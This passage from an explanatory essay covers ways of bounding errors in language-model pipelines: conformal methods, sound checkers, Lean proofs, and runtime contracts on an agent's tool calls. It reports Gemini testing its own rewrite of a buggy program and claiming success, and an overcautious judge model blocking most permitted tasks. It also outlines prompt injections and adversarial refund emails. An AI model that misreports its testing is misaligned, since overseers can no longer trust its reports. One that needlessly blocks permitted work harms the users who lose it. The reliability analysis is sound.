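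This holds for any model and any scoring method, but if the score is poor, the filter may delete almost everything, since an empty letter contains no false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) therefore samples whole answers that are likely to score well instead of deleting claims afterwards, and reports more useful answers, especially when claims depend on one another. Deleting one step of an argument can leave the next without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension that keeps the remaining steps coherent, but it requires knowing which claims depend on which.

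The 90 percent is also only an average. Suppose 90 percent of customers write in English and receive letters without errors, while 10 percent write in German and always receive a false claim. The guarantee holds, but it doesn't help the German-speaking customers. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that the standard method uses one threshold for all prompts. The shop could calibrate each language separately, but each group would still contain easy and difficult emails, and a group's average doesn't guarantee that a particular letter is free of errors.

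A person or a model also has to decide which claims are false. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), this can be another model that checks whether the reference answer supports a claim. The guarantee then applies to that model's verdicts. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that such checks may accept incomplete or misleading answers.

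It also mentions a method that lets the model abstain and limits the probability that it answers and is wrong. If the shop sets this limit at 5 percent and the model decides only 10 percent of the emails itself, half of its decisions could be wrong. The owner would have to measure the error rate among those decisions separately.

### PPDL and probabilities from a model's own judgement

Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, treat a pipeline as a probabilistic program whose output is a distribution over answers. The developer inserts `factor` statements, which raise or lower the score of a run. PPDL executes the pipeline N times and gives the result of run i the probability

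```
wᵢ / (w₁ + ... + w_N),    where wᵢ = exp(score of run i)
```

In one example, a model had to write a function for the nth centred hexagonal number. Three of five runs returned the wrong formula, 1 + 3n(n + 1), and one returned the correct one, 1 + 3n(n − 1). A majority vote would have chosen the wrong formula, but PPDL gave the correct one a probability of 0.99988.

The probability of 0.99988 comes from comparing the scores of five runs, so it does not mean that answers with that probability are correct 99.988 percent of the time. Part of each score is the probability that the same model assigns to "true" when asked whether its plan is correct, and another part comes from a program that checks the code for errors and warnings. To support 0.99988 as a contract, a tester would need about 25,000 answers with this probability, all without failure.

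More runs would not remove the dependence on the model's judgement. Mandel and colleagues define the exact result as the limit of infinitely many runs. Suppose the shop's model answers "refund" 60 percent of the time and "reject" 40 percent, and then rates the refund 0.9 and the rejection 0.1. The exact probability of a refund is

```
0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1)  =  0.54 / 0.58  ≈  0.93
```

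If the customer deserves nothing, exact inference has raised the probability of the wrong answer from 60 to 93 percent.

In the experiments, the scores sometimes helped a lot. With five weighted runs per problem, Granite 4 Small rose from 83.8 to 93.7 percent on school maths. But gpt-oss-20b fell from 20.8 to 8.0 percent on a set of programming problems. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as the scores, and leave calibration to future work.

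### What voids a contract

If the provider replaces the model or the shop rewrites the prompt, even to correct a mistake, the owner needs another 299 emails to restore the 1 percent bound. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long period without failures can give confidence in the repair.

The emails can also change while the program stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, because people use it differently. Results from testing on June emails may not apply to the weeks after Christmas, when many customers return presents that somebody else bought. The program's decisions can also change later emails, if customers learn which stories lead to refunds. Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually as the inputs move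 away from the tested ones. This requires a way to measure how far apart two inputs are in meaning, which they say is still missing for language models.

An attacker can choose which emails to send instead of drawing them at random from D. Even if only one ordinary email in 1,000 makes the model pay a refund it shouldn't, somebody who discovers such an email can send it repeatedly. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leading models failed to recognise 12.24 percent of ordinary requests outside their permitted domain, and 70.72 percent after adversarial rewording. Testing a contract on the ordinary requests alone would not have revealed the higher failure rate.

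A contract can also hold while its predicate fails to detect errors that matter. Suppose the owner counts a decision as wrong only if the customer complains. Customers who receive too little will often complain, but those who receive 180 dollars for a 20-dollar lamp probably won't. The model could overpay in all 299 trials and still pass, and more trials with the same predicate would not reveal the problem.

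## What does checking each output against a formal specification add?

A probabilistic contract limits how often a model fails, but the shop can't use it to tell whether a given refund is one of the failures. A checker examines each answer before the program uses it. This works best for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if the factors were guessed.

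### An unreliable generator with a reliable checker

Let Q(x, y) mean that y is a valid answer to the problem x. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid answers:

```
if check(x, y) = accept, then Q(x, y)
```

The generator does not appear in this condition, so the guarantee is model-independent. The generator's randomness only affects how often the pipeline finds an answer. If each attempt independently has a probability q of producing one that the checker accepts, then

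```
P(at least one accepted answer in n attempts)  =  1 − (1 − q)ⁿ
```

If each attempt independently passes the check with probability q = 0.1, the chance that at least one passes is 65 percent in ten attempts and 99.5 percent in 50. If a new version of the model halves q, the pipeline needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same success rate, but the answers it accepts are as valid as before. If q is zero for some problem, the pipeline never answers it. The pipeline is still sound, because soundness only requires that the answers it accepts are valid.

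In the shop, the model could output an order number based on the email, and ordinary code would check that order against the 30-day return rule. Any refund that passes the check satisfies the rule, regardless of how the model produced the number.

### Mathematics checked in Lean

The proof assistant Lean lets mathematicians use language models in this way. A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. The kernel applies the same test whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

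On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem that an internal Claude model had found. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the 3,753-line Lean proof on their own computer, and three separate kernels accepted it. The auditors found no non-standard axioms and no use of `sorry`, a word that stands in for a missing proof. When they deleted the condition that the subspace must be closed, a change that makes the theorem false, the proof no longer passed.

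Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite result. Without Lean, anyone refuting them would have had to find the mistake in each.

People can rely on a checked proof without understanding it. Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with 17.4 million lines of Lean. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said that nobody understood the proof but that he had more confidence in it than in any other.

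### When the checker is wrong

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

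In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura is more hopeful, because the false proof needed two separate bugs and the current version of nanoda had already fixed one of them.

Lean's developers have since reduced the risk further. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announces four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. Some trust is still necessary, because Lean's original kernel checked that proof and the compiler that builds con-leche could have bugs. Breitner, who created con-leche, had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

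A guarantee that holds "whatever the model returns" therefore still depends on an assumption about a fairly small program, which many people can inspect and attack, but it requires no assumption about the language model.

### A model that makes suggestions to a solver

Engineers use the same arrangement with SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. Software verification tools rely on them heavily. Lv, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays*, address conditions about every position in an array, on which solvers often give up. One of their examples is, in simplified form:

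```
0 ≤ t < n
x < 0
for every i from 0 to n − 1:   B[i] ≥ 0
where B is the array A after writing x at position t
```

These conditions contradict each other, because B[t] is x, which is negative. A solver has to find the right position to check, and in real problems many layers of definitions may hide it. Lv and colleagues' system, LinguaArray, uses a language model to suggest positions. If the model suggests i = t, the solver replaces the third condition with B[t] ≥ 0 and finds the contradiction. A condition on every position implies the condition on any one of them, so the original problem has no solution either. If the model suggests i = 0 instead, the solver finds no contradiction and the system draws no conclusion.

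To show that a problem has a solution, the model suggests an extra condition, such as i ≠ j, that narrows the search. Any solution that meets this condition also solves the original problem. If the solver finds none, the condition may have ruled out every solution, so the system reports "no solution" only after the solver has proved that the original problem implies the condition.

The researchers tested 1,015 standard problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. The solver Z3 solved 141 alone and 701 with suggestions from DeepSeek-V3.2. It solved 436 with random suggestions of the right form, so random suggestions were enough to produce more than half of the gain. Answers found with random suggestions are just as valid as the others.

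Three runs with a newer DeepSeek model each solved about 690 problems, but only 602 were solved in all three, so the model's randomness affected which problems got an answer. An answer could be wrong only if there were a bug in Z3 or in the code that prepares the formulas.

### The statement and what somebody wanted

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

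```
∀ a b c n : ℕ,  n ≥ 3  →  a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Since the statement is false, no proof of it would pass. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because a proof can still pass. In the 1980s, mathematicians had found operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. If Claude's formal statement had allowed any Banach space, the kernels could have accepted a proof of this old result, so Go Check Yourself traced every definition in the statement to confirm that it required a Hilbert space.

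*Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, describes similar mistakes in software. Its writers asked an early version of Gemini to test a sorting program that contained a deliberate bug. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success. The post also warns of accidentally trivial proofs. For example, a proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves what each program does is nearly useless if it assumes that every program terminates.

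Software can catch only some of these tricks. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small Lean files, one honest and six misleading, several of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposed two, and running the kernel again exposed a third. The other three used misleading definitions and passed every automated check, so a person had to read the definitions to find them.

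How much reading this takes varies widely. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's reviewed library, before anyone had a proof, so Claude could not choose a convenient version. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of new definitions, and Xena Project knew of nobody who had checked them all carefully.

### How often the formal version is wrong

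In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within a day because of errors. None of the three had Lean code. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38, or 13 percent, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered these theorems, so these were gaps in coverage, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with code could easily have been misled.

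A much smaller audit gave a worse result. The website Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all of them, but *The Footprint Moved* reports that thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying text. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of every mathematical text, though a person can still resolve them in a particular text. A Lean proof that differs from the written one still proves the theorem if the formal statement is the intended one, but it does not verify the written argument.

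*Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports success rates for earlier tools that write formal specifications. One tool converted 71 percent of a set of automotive requirements from Bosch into formal ones. Another translated English into temporal logic with 94.4 percent accuracy, and a third produced specifications for 279 of 384 programs. The third tool revises each specification using feedback from a verifier that compares it with the program. If the program has a bug, the tool could produce a specification that describes the buggy behaviour and passes verification. Newer models probably translate better, but Beg and colleagues still had an expert review every specification in their own experiments.

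Miranda (2026) divides the work the same way in *Asking the Right Question*: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." For the shop, the question includes when the 30 days begin. If the policy counts from delivery but the code counts from the order date, the checker will always reject a customer whose lamp was ordered more than 30 days ago but arrived within the last 30.

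### Contracts over an agent's tool calls

An agent's actions often depend on one another, so a rule may have to cover a whole sequence. ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, records an agent's tool calls as a trace and compares the trace with contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. Both are formulas in temporal logic, which adds the operators "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Their refund example has no assumption, and its guarantee amounts to this:

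```
(no refund) until approval
and  always (if refund, then amount ≤ 42)
```

Software turns each formula into a monitor that gives one of three verdicts after every event.

- FAIL means that the agent has broken the guarantee and nothing it does later can repair this.
- IDLE means that the assumption has failed for good, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- ACTIVE means that neither has happened, although the agent may still owe an action.

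A trace for a broken lamp might look like this:

| Proposed call | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| look up the order | ACTIVE | runs |
| request and receive approval | ACTIVE | runs |
| refund 50 dollars | FAIL | the monitor blocks the call and removes it from the trace |
| refund 42 dollars | ACTIVE | runs |

After the third call, the agent receives a message that names the broken contract, so it can try again.

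In this formula, "until" requires the approval to happen eventually, so an agent that correctly turns down a claim and never requests approval would end the session with FAIL. The shop probably wants "no refund before approval, or no refund at all", a form that Xiao and colleagues use elsewhere.

### What ContrAgent achieved

The researchers tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and hotels. Company rules permitted some tasks and forbade others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives averages in percent.

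| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91 | 32 |
| Rules in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| A second model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt stopped only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98 percent.

When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe traces from 23 models, however, ContrAgent detected only about 75 percent of them. They attribute the misses to rules missing from the contract library, but this doesn't explain why the same library did so much better in the live test. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

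In a replay of recorded prompt injections against 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. The monitor took its list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a real shop wouldn't have. Most of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call, for instance because they only changed what the agent wrote to the user.

### What such rules can express

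A contract can refer to anything the monitor can read from the calls: which tool the agent used, with what arguments, in what order, how often and with whose permission. This is enough to enforce rules that a check on a single call could not, such as "at most two transfers" or "no changes to the file after the audit".

Checking each output against a formal specification is not enough to determine whether a customer deserves a refund or whether a letter is misleading. Some rules are precise but depend on facts outside the trace. Xiao and colleagues could express 37 rules for a benchmark with three written company policies, but left out those that needed information from the company's database. Their monitor detects untrusted data by looking for copied values, so it misses information that a model has reworded.

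Like the spending monitor, ContrAgent can refuse an action but not force one. If a contract requires the agent to eventually send a confirmation after every refund, the contract stays ACTIVE until the session ends. The monitor can then remind the agent and record a failure, but the customer has already received the refund without a confirmation.

The results also depend on which rules the specification includes. In the benchmark with 37 rules, Claude 3.7 did not complete a single task four times out of four without breaking a rule. Almost every successful run broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Excluding that rule raised the share of tasks completed all four times without a violation from zero to 59, 26 and 19 percent in the three areas.

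### Checkers that are models

For requirements that no formula can express, developers often use a second language model as a judge. It can assess the tone of a letter, for example, but it can also accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and both error rates matter. In the customer-service test, the judging model stopped as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also blocked so many legitimate calls that the agent completed only 24 percent of the permitted tasks. When a task had more than nine rules, the completion rate fell to 6 percent.

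Suppose a share w of the generator's answers is wrong, and the checker passes a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

```
wrong share of accepted answers  =  w·b / (w·b + (1 − w)·a)
```

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

| Checker | Passes right | Passes wrong | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 98% | 0% | 882 | 0% |
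| Makes different mistakes from the generator | 98% | 5% | 887 | 0.6% |
| Shares many of its mistakes | 98% | 50% | 932 | 5.4% |
| Overcautious | 25% | 2% | 227 | 0.9% |

In the second row, the checker passes 882 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 0.6 percent of the answers it passes are wrong (5/887). In the third, it passes the same number of right answers but 50 wrong ones, which raises the error rate to about 5.4 percent (50/932). The checker cuts the error rate eighteenfold in the second row but less than twofold in the third. The overcautious checker lets few errors through, but the staff have to handle the other 773 emails.

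Using a different company's model as the checker may not prevent shared mistakes. If a customer's email makes a convincing but false claim that a lamp is broken, two models that read it will probably both treat it as true. An email can also contain instructions for both the generator and the checker. A photograph of the lamp or the record of a returned parcel would help more, because it would give the checker information that the generator didn't have.

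Retries, which are harmless with a sound checker, also become risky. Suppose the generator always gets a certain email wrong, and the checker has an independent 5 percent chance of passing each wrong answer. If the program tries up to ten times, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A sound checker would reject all ten, and the email would go to the staff.

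The shop has to measure b on answers that are known to be wrong. If the checker rejects all of 59 independent wrong answers, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the checker passes fewer than 5 percent of wrong answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, the staff have to judge about 590 answers to find 59 wrong ones.

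## Why does notation persuade, and what is it good for without a guarantee?

Notation can make a weak claim look strong because human readers may judge an elegant formula differently from a clumsy one. Lean's kernel applies the same test to both, but most formulas in papers about model pipelines have only human readers. Notation that guarantees nothing can still help those readers, for instance by revealing that two developers mean different things by "refund".

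### Mathiness

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use "mathiness", a term from the economist Paul Romer, for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they relate. (Zachary Lipton is not the Lipton who criticised program verification.) Vague definitions can hide problems in the theory, while apparent technical depth makes a weak argument in the prose look stronger. Early in Lipton's doctoral studies, an experienced postdoc advised adding more equations to a paper, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth even when they are hard to follow.

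Some theorems do little to support a paper's main claim. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks, includes a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. The proof was also later found to be wrong, but Adam's good results in practice did not depend on it. Steinhardt admits to a similar fault in a 2015 paper, which discusses "staged strong Doeblin chains" that have little to do with the algorithm it proposes.

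Other claims are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. One paper cites a result from physics that in high dimensions, local minima are likely to have an error "very close" to the lowest possible one. Readers can't tell whether the gap shrinks to zero as the dimension grows or is just small in typical settings. Researchers also cite theorems that don't apply, such as the "no free lunch" theorem, which they often use to justify methods without guarantees even though it doesn't rule out methods with guarantees.

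Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2013 paper on counterfactual reasoning by Léon Bottou and others as a good example. It contains a lot of mathematics but ties it to practical problems in online advertising. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. λ-RLM's power law fails this test because a planner that relies on it can accept plans that miss the accuracy target.

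Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples from their own work and that of established researchers, to avoid singling out junior ones. The examples show that mathiness exists, but not how common it is or whether it sways reviewers.

### An experiment with a meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether mathematics makes research look better. The participants were 200 American adults with a postgraduate degree, mostly a master's, whom Eriksson recruited online for 50 cents each. They read two abstracts of published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100. For half of the participants, the first abstract ended with an extra sentence, and for the other half the second did:

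```
A mathematical model (TPP = T0 − fT0·df² − fTP·df) is developed
to describe sequential effects.
```

The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract. The table shows how many points higher participants rated the abstract with the sentence. The 95 percent intervals follow from Eriksson's means and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage | 95% interval |
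|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson concludes that people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine don't show the effect. But the 16 people with medical degrees are too few to support that conclusion for medicine, since their interval includes the average for the humanities. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

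Most people who write and review papers about language models belong in the first row, where the equation made no clear difference. But they may find it easier to dismiss a stray formula in an abstract about foragers than a plausible theorem in their own field, and Eriksson didn't test the second case. The experiment also can't show that mathematical training protects people, because the groups may differ in other ways.

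Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and experiments on related effects have had mixed results. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants, in which jargon could make explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand. Laypeople assumed that the jargon filled gaps. But three preregistered studies in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) generally failed to reproduce a similar effect. The blog Southern Fried Science quotes two researchers, Fawcett and Higginson, who found that heavy use of mathematics seems to deter many biologists.

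### Equations in peer review

*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) measured which features of machine learning papers go with acceptance at conferences. Among about 25,000 submissions to the conference ICLR, one standard deviation more mathematical notation went with about 6 percent higher odds of acceptance, with the other features held equal. In a larger sample from several conferences, the figure was about 21 percent, but that sample is less reliable because it counts a paper as rejected if it uses a conference's template but doesn't appear in the proceedings. The figure for paper length was about 60 percent in both samples, and for words such as "Theorem" and "Proof" it was only 3 and 6 percent. These figures don't show that the notation persuaded anyone, because papers with more notation may also be better.

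Reviewers often say little about the mathematics. According to *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of peer reviews, 42.7 percent of human reviews engaged substantively with equations or formal results, compared with 75.8 percent of GPT-5's reviews. Some of the papers may have had few equations. A reviewer can also discuss a theorem at length without noticing that its proof is wrong.

Language models that grade proofs can also be too generous. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade university-level proofs that experts had also graded. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7 percent. Two of the seven models tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Even at a correlation of 0.17, LaTeX density accounts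 for only about 3 percent of the variation in scores.

De Wynter's *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2025) is a much broader survey, covering more than 2,000 papers from 2020 to 2024. It assesses criteria such as statistical tests and reproducibility, and finds a rise in claims about models' reasoning abilities made without human evaluation. It doesn't measure notation, so it doesn't show whether papers with more formulas have weaker evidence.

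### The theorem that hallucination is inevitable

Pessimistic theorems are just as easy to overread. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that returns an answer to every prompt. A truth function f gives the one correct answer to each prompt, and any other answer is a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. In simplified form:

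1. List the models as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and the prompts as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on.
2. As the correct answer to x₁, choose any string that M₁ does not return.
3. As the correct answer to x₂, choose a string that neither M₁ nor M₂ returns.
4. Continue in this way, so that the correct answer to each xᵢ differs from the answers of M₁ to Mᵢ.

M₅ is then wrong on x₅ and every later prompt, and in general each model on the list is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

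The proof is valid, but the title suggests that a model must hallucinate about whatever people use it for. The theorem shows only that for any such list of models, there is some truth function on which they all fail. The shop's truth function would come from its refund policy, which nobody wrote to make the model fail. A program that adds two numbers also counts as a model here, and it is never wrong about addition. The theorem also doesn't show how often a model errs. It counts any answer other than the correct one as a hallucination, usually including "I don't know".

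In reply, Suzuki and colleagues proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that with enough good training data, developers can make the probability of a hallucination as small as they like. Both theorems can be true, because an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny probability. Suppose half of the shop's emails have one sentence, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. A model that is wrong on every email of more than 20 sentences is wrong on infinitely many possible emails, but on fewer than one in a million of those that arrive.

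This more hopeful theorem doesn't imply that any existing model has had enough data. It also concerns prompts that arrive at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the weakness and deliberately writes 21 sentences.

### Hex and a common vocabulary

Even without a guarantee, notation may help people define terms precisely, notice missing cases, write tests and build later proofs. These are claims about what happens when people use notation, so researchers can test them.

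González and Nori (2023), in *Beyond Words*, wanted to give terms such as "hallucination" an exact meaning. Their framework, Hex, compares two routes from a problem to its solution:

```
direct route:      apply the query q to the data σ
through a model:   write σ and q as text, run the model,
                   and read the reply as data
```

If both routes lead to compatible results, the diagram of the two routes commutes. If they don't, the model has hallucinated or is misaligned. Hex makes users specify what "compatible" means, because the choice determines what is tested. Suppose the problem is 12 + 13 and the model replies 29. If compatible means equal, the test is for value accuracy and the reply is a hallucination. If it only means that both results are integers, the test is for schema validity, so 29 passes and only a reply such as "a tiger" fails.

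González and Nori also distinguish chain-of-thought prompting, in which one prompt lists all the steps of a task, from what they call chain-of-thought reasoning, in which each step gets its own model call. People often confuse the two. In their example, GPT-4 correctly drew a square inside a circle inside a hexagon only with separate calls. They show just one drawing per method, but they cite another group's study of models checking their own answers, in which separate prompts did better than a combined one.

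The mathematics adds little to these distinctions. Two lemmas state that a method is valid if and only if its diagram commutes, which follows directly from the definition. A corollary states that the two methods produce the same output only if both diagrams commute. This is false, because both methods could give the same wrong answer, such as 29. The corollary also reverses the order of the steps in the lemmas, and order can matter. If the shop subtracts 4 dollars for postage from the lamp's 20-dollar price and then halves the result, it pays 8 dollars, but if it halves the price first, it pays 6.

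At least the notation makes these mistakes easy to find. A vague claim that the two methods are "equivalent under suitable conditions" would be harder to refute.

To test the vocabulary, two groups of developers could label the same 100 model errors, one using Hex's definitions and the other using ordinary descriptions. If the definitions help, developers in the first group should agree with one another more often than those in the second. González and Nori report no such test.

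### Missing cases

Writing out types can reveal gaps, such as the malformed replies in the shop's program, and so can examples. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model gpt-oss-120b repeatedly rewrote a prompt for sorting support tickets into three levels of urgency. The original prompt got six of eight tickets right, and the best new one got seven. No version got the remaining ticket right, because it lay exactly on the boundary between the second and third levels.

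One more correct ticket out of eight is weak evidence that the rewriting helped. But the ticket that always failed did reveal an ambiguity in the rules, which a person has to settle. The winning prompt also included some of the model's deliberations and broke off in the middle of a guideline, and no part of the program checked for these defects. A contract for the rewriting step might have caught them, but nobody wrote one.

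Eight labelled examples were enough to find the ambiguity here, without types or logical symbols. To find out what notation adds, one could plant gaps in the descriptions of several pipelines and have developers look for them. Half the developers would get a typed description and half an equally careful one in English. If both groups found the same number of gaps, the benefit would come from the care, not the symbols.

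### Tests and version comparison

Dingler uses "prompt engineering" to mean trying out wordings and judging the replies by eye. Programmatic prompting treats a prompt as software with a specification, tests, an owner and a version history. One of Dingler's examples is a contract for a prompt that summarises support tickets and rates their urgency. The rating must agree with a written rubric on at least 97 percent of 114 reference tickets. Dingler argues that without such a criterion, nobody can say whether a new version is worse.

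In Dingler's illustration, agreement falls from 111 of 114 tickets (97.4 percent) to 104 (91.2 percent) when the provider replaces the model. The prompt stays the same, so a developer who checked only its wording would miss the change. But passing the test is weaker evidence than the contract implies. Even if the tickets are a random sample, 111 successes only show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 93 percent. The model would have to get all 114 right to support a rate above 97 percent.

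Dingler also discusses an incident in May 2025, when an unreviewed change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI said it would publish its prompts and require a review of every change. Both measures work for a prompt in plain English.

Some people object that it is too early to formalise a practice that changes so quickly. Dingler replies that the proposal doesn't depend on particular tools, and that specifications, tests and version histories have survived every change of technology since the 1960s. This is a good argument for tests and version histories, which are easy to extend when the practice changes, but it is less convincing for specifications, because a hasty one can do harm. If the shop's contract covered only the choice between refund and rejection, the staff might tune the prompt to meet it while the refund amounts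 got worse.

Testing prompts also costs money on every run, whereas Dingler regards ordinary software tests as practically free. Whether the discipline is worth this cost is an empirical question, and Dingler doesn't compare teams that follow it with teams that don't. Such a comparison would have to count the harmful changes each team released and the hours and model calls each spent on testing.

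### Definitions for later proofs

A definition sometimes becomes useful years after someone writes it, as the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library did when Claude's proof appeared in November 2026. For the shop, defining `pay` as a function made the proof of the 200-dollar cap only a few lines long.

A definition provides this benefit only if a later proof can use it unchanged. That would be difficult with Hex, because González and Nori represent the model's part of the diagram by an unknown function. A proof that the diagram commutes would need an assumption about that function that already contained most of the conclusion. Current tools cover only syntax, so Dingler lists as an open problem the design of languages that can state what a model call must do in a form that can be checked. The shop's line `deserved : Text → {yes, no}` also doesn't specify which customers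 deserve a refund.

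## How should an assurance case treat a model call?

By now the shop could have a proof of its payment cap, a parser that rejects malformed replies and a test on a few hundred emails. The owner still has to decide whether the program may pay customers without staff approval. In an assurance case, the owner states what must be true for that to be acceptable and explains why the evidence is good enough.

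### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases, the assurance cases that deal with safety, to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also write them for cars, railways and medical devices. A case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Many teams draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), whose symbols Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe:

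- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim that is either true or false.
- A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one.
- A solution, drawn as a circle, is a piece of evidence.
- Context, assumptions and justifications hang at the side. They define terms, state what the team takes for granted and give reasons for its choices.
- A hollow diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported it yet.

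Here is one branch of the shop's case, with indentation in place of arrows:

```
G2    (goal)        No day's refunds exceed 1,000 dollars
  C     (context)     a day runs from midnight to midnight, shop time
  S     (strategy)    show that the rule works and that every payment obeys it
    G2.1  (goal)        The monitor's rule keeps the total within 1,000 dollars
            (solution)    the proof
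    G2.2  (goal)        Every payment passes through the monitor
            (assumption)  nobody has copied the payment service's password
            (solution)    a review of the server's configuration
```

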